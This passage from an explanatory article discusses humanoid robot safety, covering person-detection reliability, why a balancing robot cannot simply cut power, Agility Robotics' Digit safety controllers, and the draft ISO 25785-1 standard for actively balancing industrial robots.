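Person detection must be extremely accurate. If people approach a robot 20 times an hour and every missed detection is dangerous, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one miss in 20 million approaches. Two detectors could meet this limit if each missed about one approach in 4,500 and their misses were independent, but darkness or a stack of boxes can hide a person from both.

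Agility plans to use AI to detect people. NVIDIA, which supplies the onboard computer, says the two companies will check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against standards including ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on AI in safety functions, before a third party certifies them. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* argues that developers should measure how well such models perform and how they fail, and keep monitoring them after deployment because conditions can drift from those in the training data. Monitoring can reveal that a detector is getting worse, but perhaps only after it has missed someone.

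### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

Even a perfect detector protects people only if it triggers a safe response. An arm can brake and then cut its power, but a standing humanoid falls if its power is cut. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground, its lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds once nothing corrects it. If a rigid robot 1.75 metres tall topples like a pole, its head hits the ground at about 7 m/s, and the robot can land on someone 1.75 metres away.

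*Built for the Real World* describes an earlier Agility safety controller that was external to the robot. If communication with it failed, the robot fell, which created risks the company hadn't accounted for.

Agility then added an onboard safety controller and a *category 1 stop*, which brings a machine to rest under control before removing power. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. Agility said this still wasn't enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so the robots stayed behind barriers.

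A legged robot takes time to make a controlled stop, which increases the required separation. Suppose a walking humanoid needs 1.5 seconds to stop and sit down, and moves 0.3 metres while doing so. With the other values from the earlier example, it has to start stopping when the person is 1.6 × 1.6 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 3.16 metres away. The stop also relies on the legs and the balance controller, so their failures count towards the failure rate of the safety function.

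The right response also depends on the robot's state. Cutting the power would have been dangerous while the G1 was upright, but would probably have ended the thrashing once the robot was on the ground. A humanoid's safety controller therefore has to detect reliably whether the robot is standing, falling or lying down.

### Digit 5 and the standard for balancing robots

Digit 5 is Agility Robotics' first humanoid designed to work near people without barriers (*Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, press release, 15 September 2026). The company states that the robot uses several kinds of sensor to monitor for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down. An independent safety controller triggers the response when someone is within an unsafe distance. Lights and sounds indicate where the robot is about to move.

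*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and shortens any fall, so the robot is closer to being able to lose power safely, as a robot arm can. A single staged scene shows that the robot can do this, but not how often it would fail to detect someone or lose its balance while kneeling.

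Agility has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Claims Journal quotes Daniel Diez, the company's chief business officer, as saying that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass enclosure. According to the same article, humanoids with legs are less predictable than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger risk near people.

No finished international standard covers such a robot. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, doesn't address industrial settings. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that research has been slow to adopt the key existing safety standards.

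The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO lists it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage when the requirements can still change. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

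Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development of the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so it would be finished around mid-2028. New EU rules for machinery take effect in early 2027. For more than a year, manufacturers may therefore have to show that their humanoids are safe without a dedicated standard to follow.

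Agility proposed the standard and helps lead its development. The company has more relevant experience than most, but it has an interest in requirements that its own robot can meet. Other manufacturers and independent safety engineers are also helping to draft the standard, which should limit Agility's influence.

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and leaves the safety of particular applications to a second part. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It would not cover a G1 performing for a crowd.
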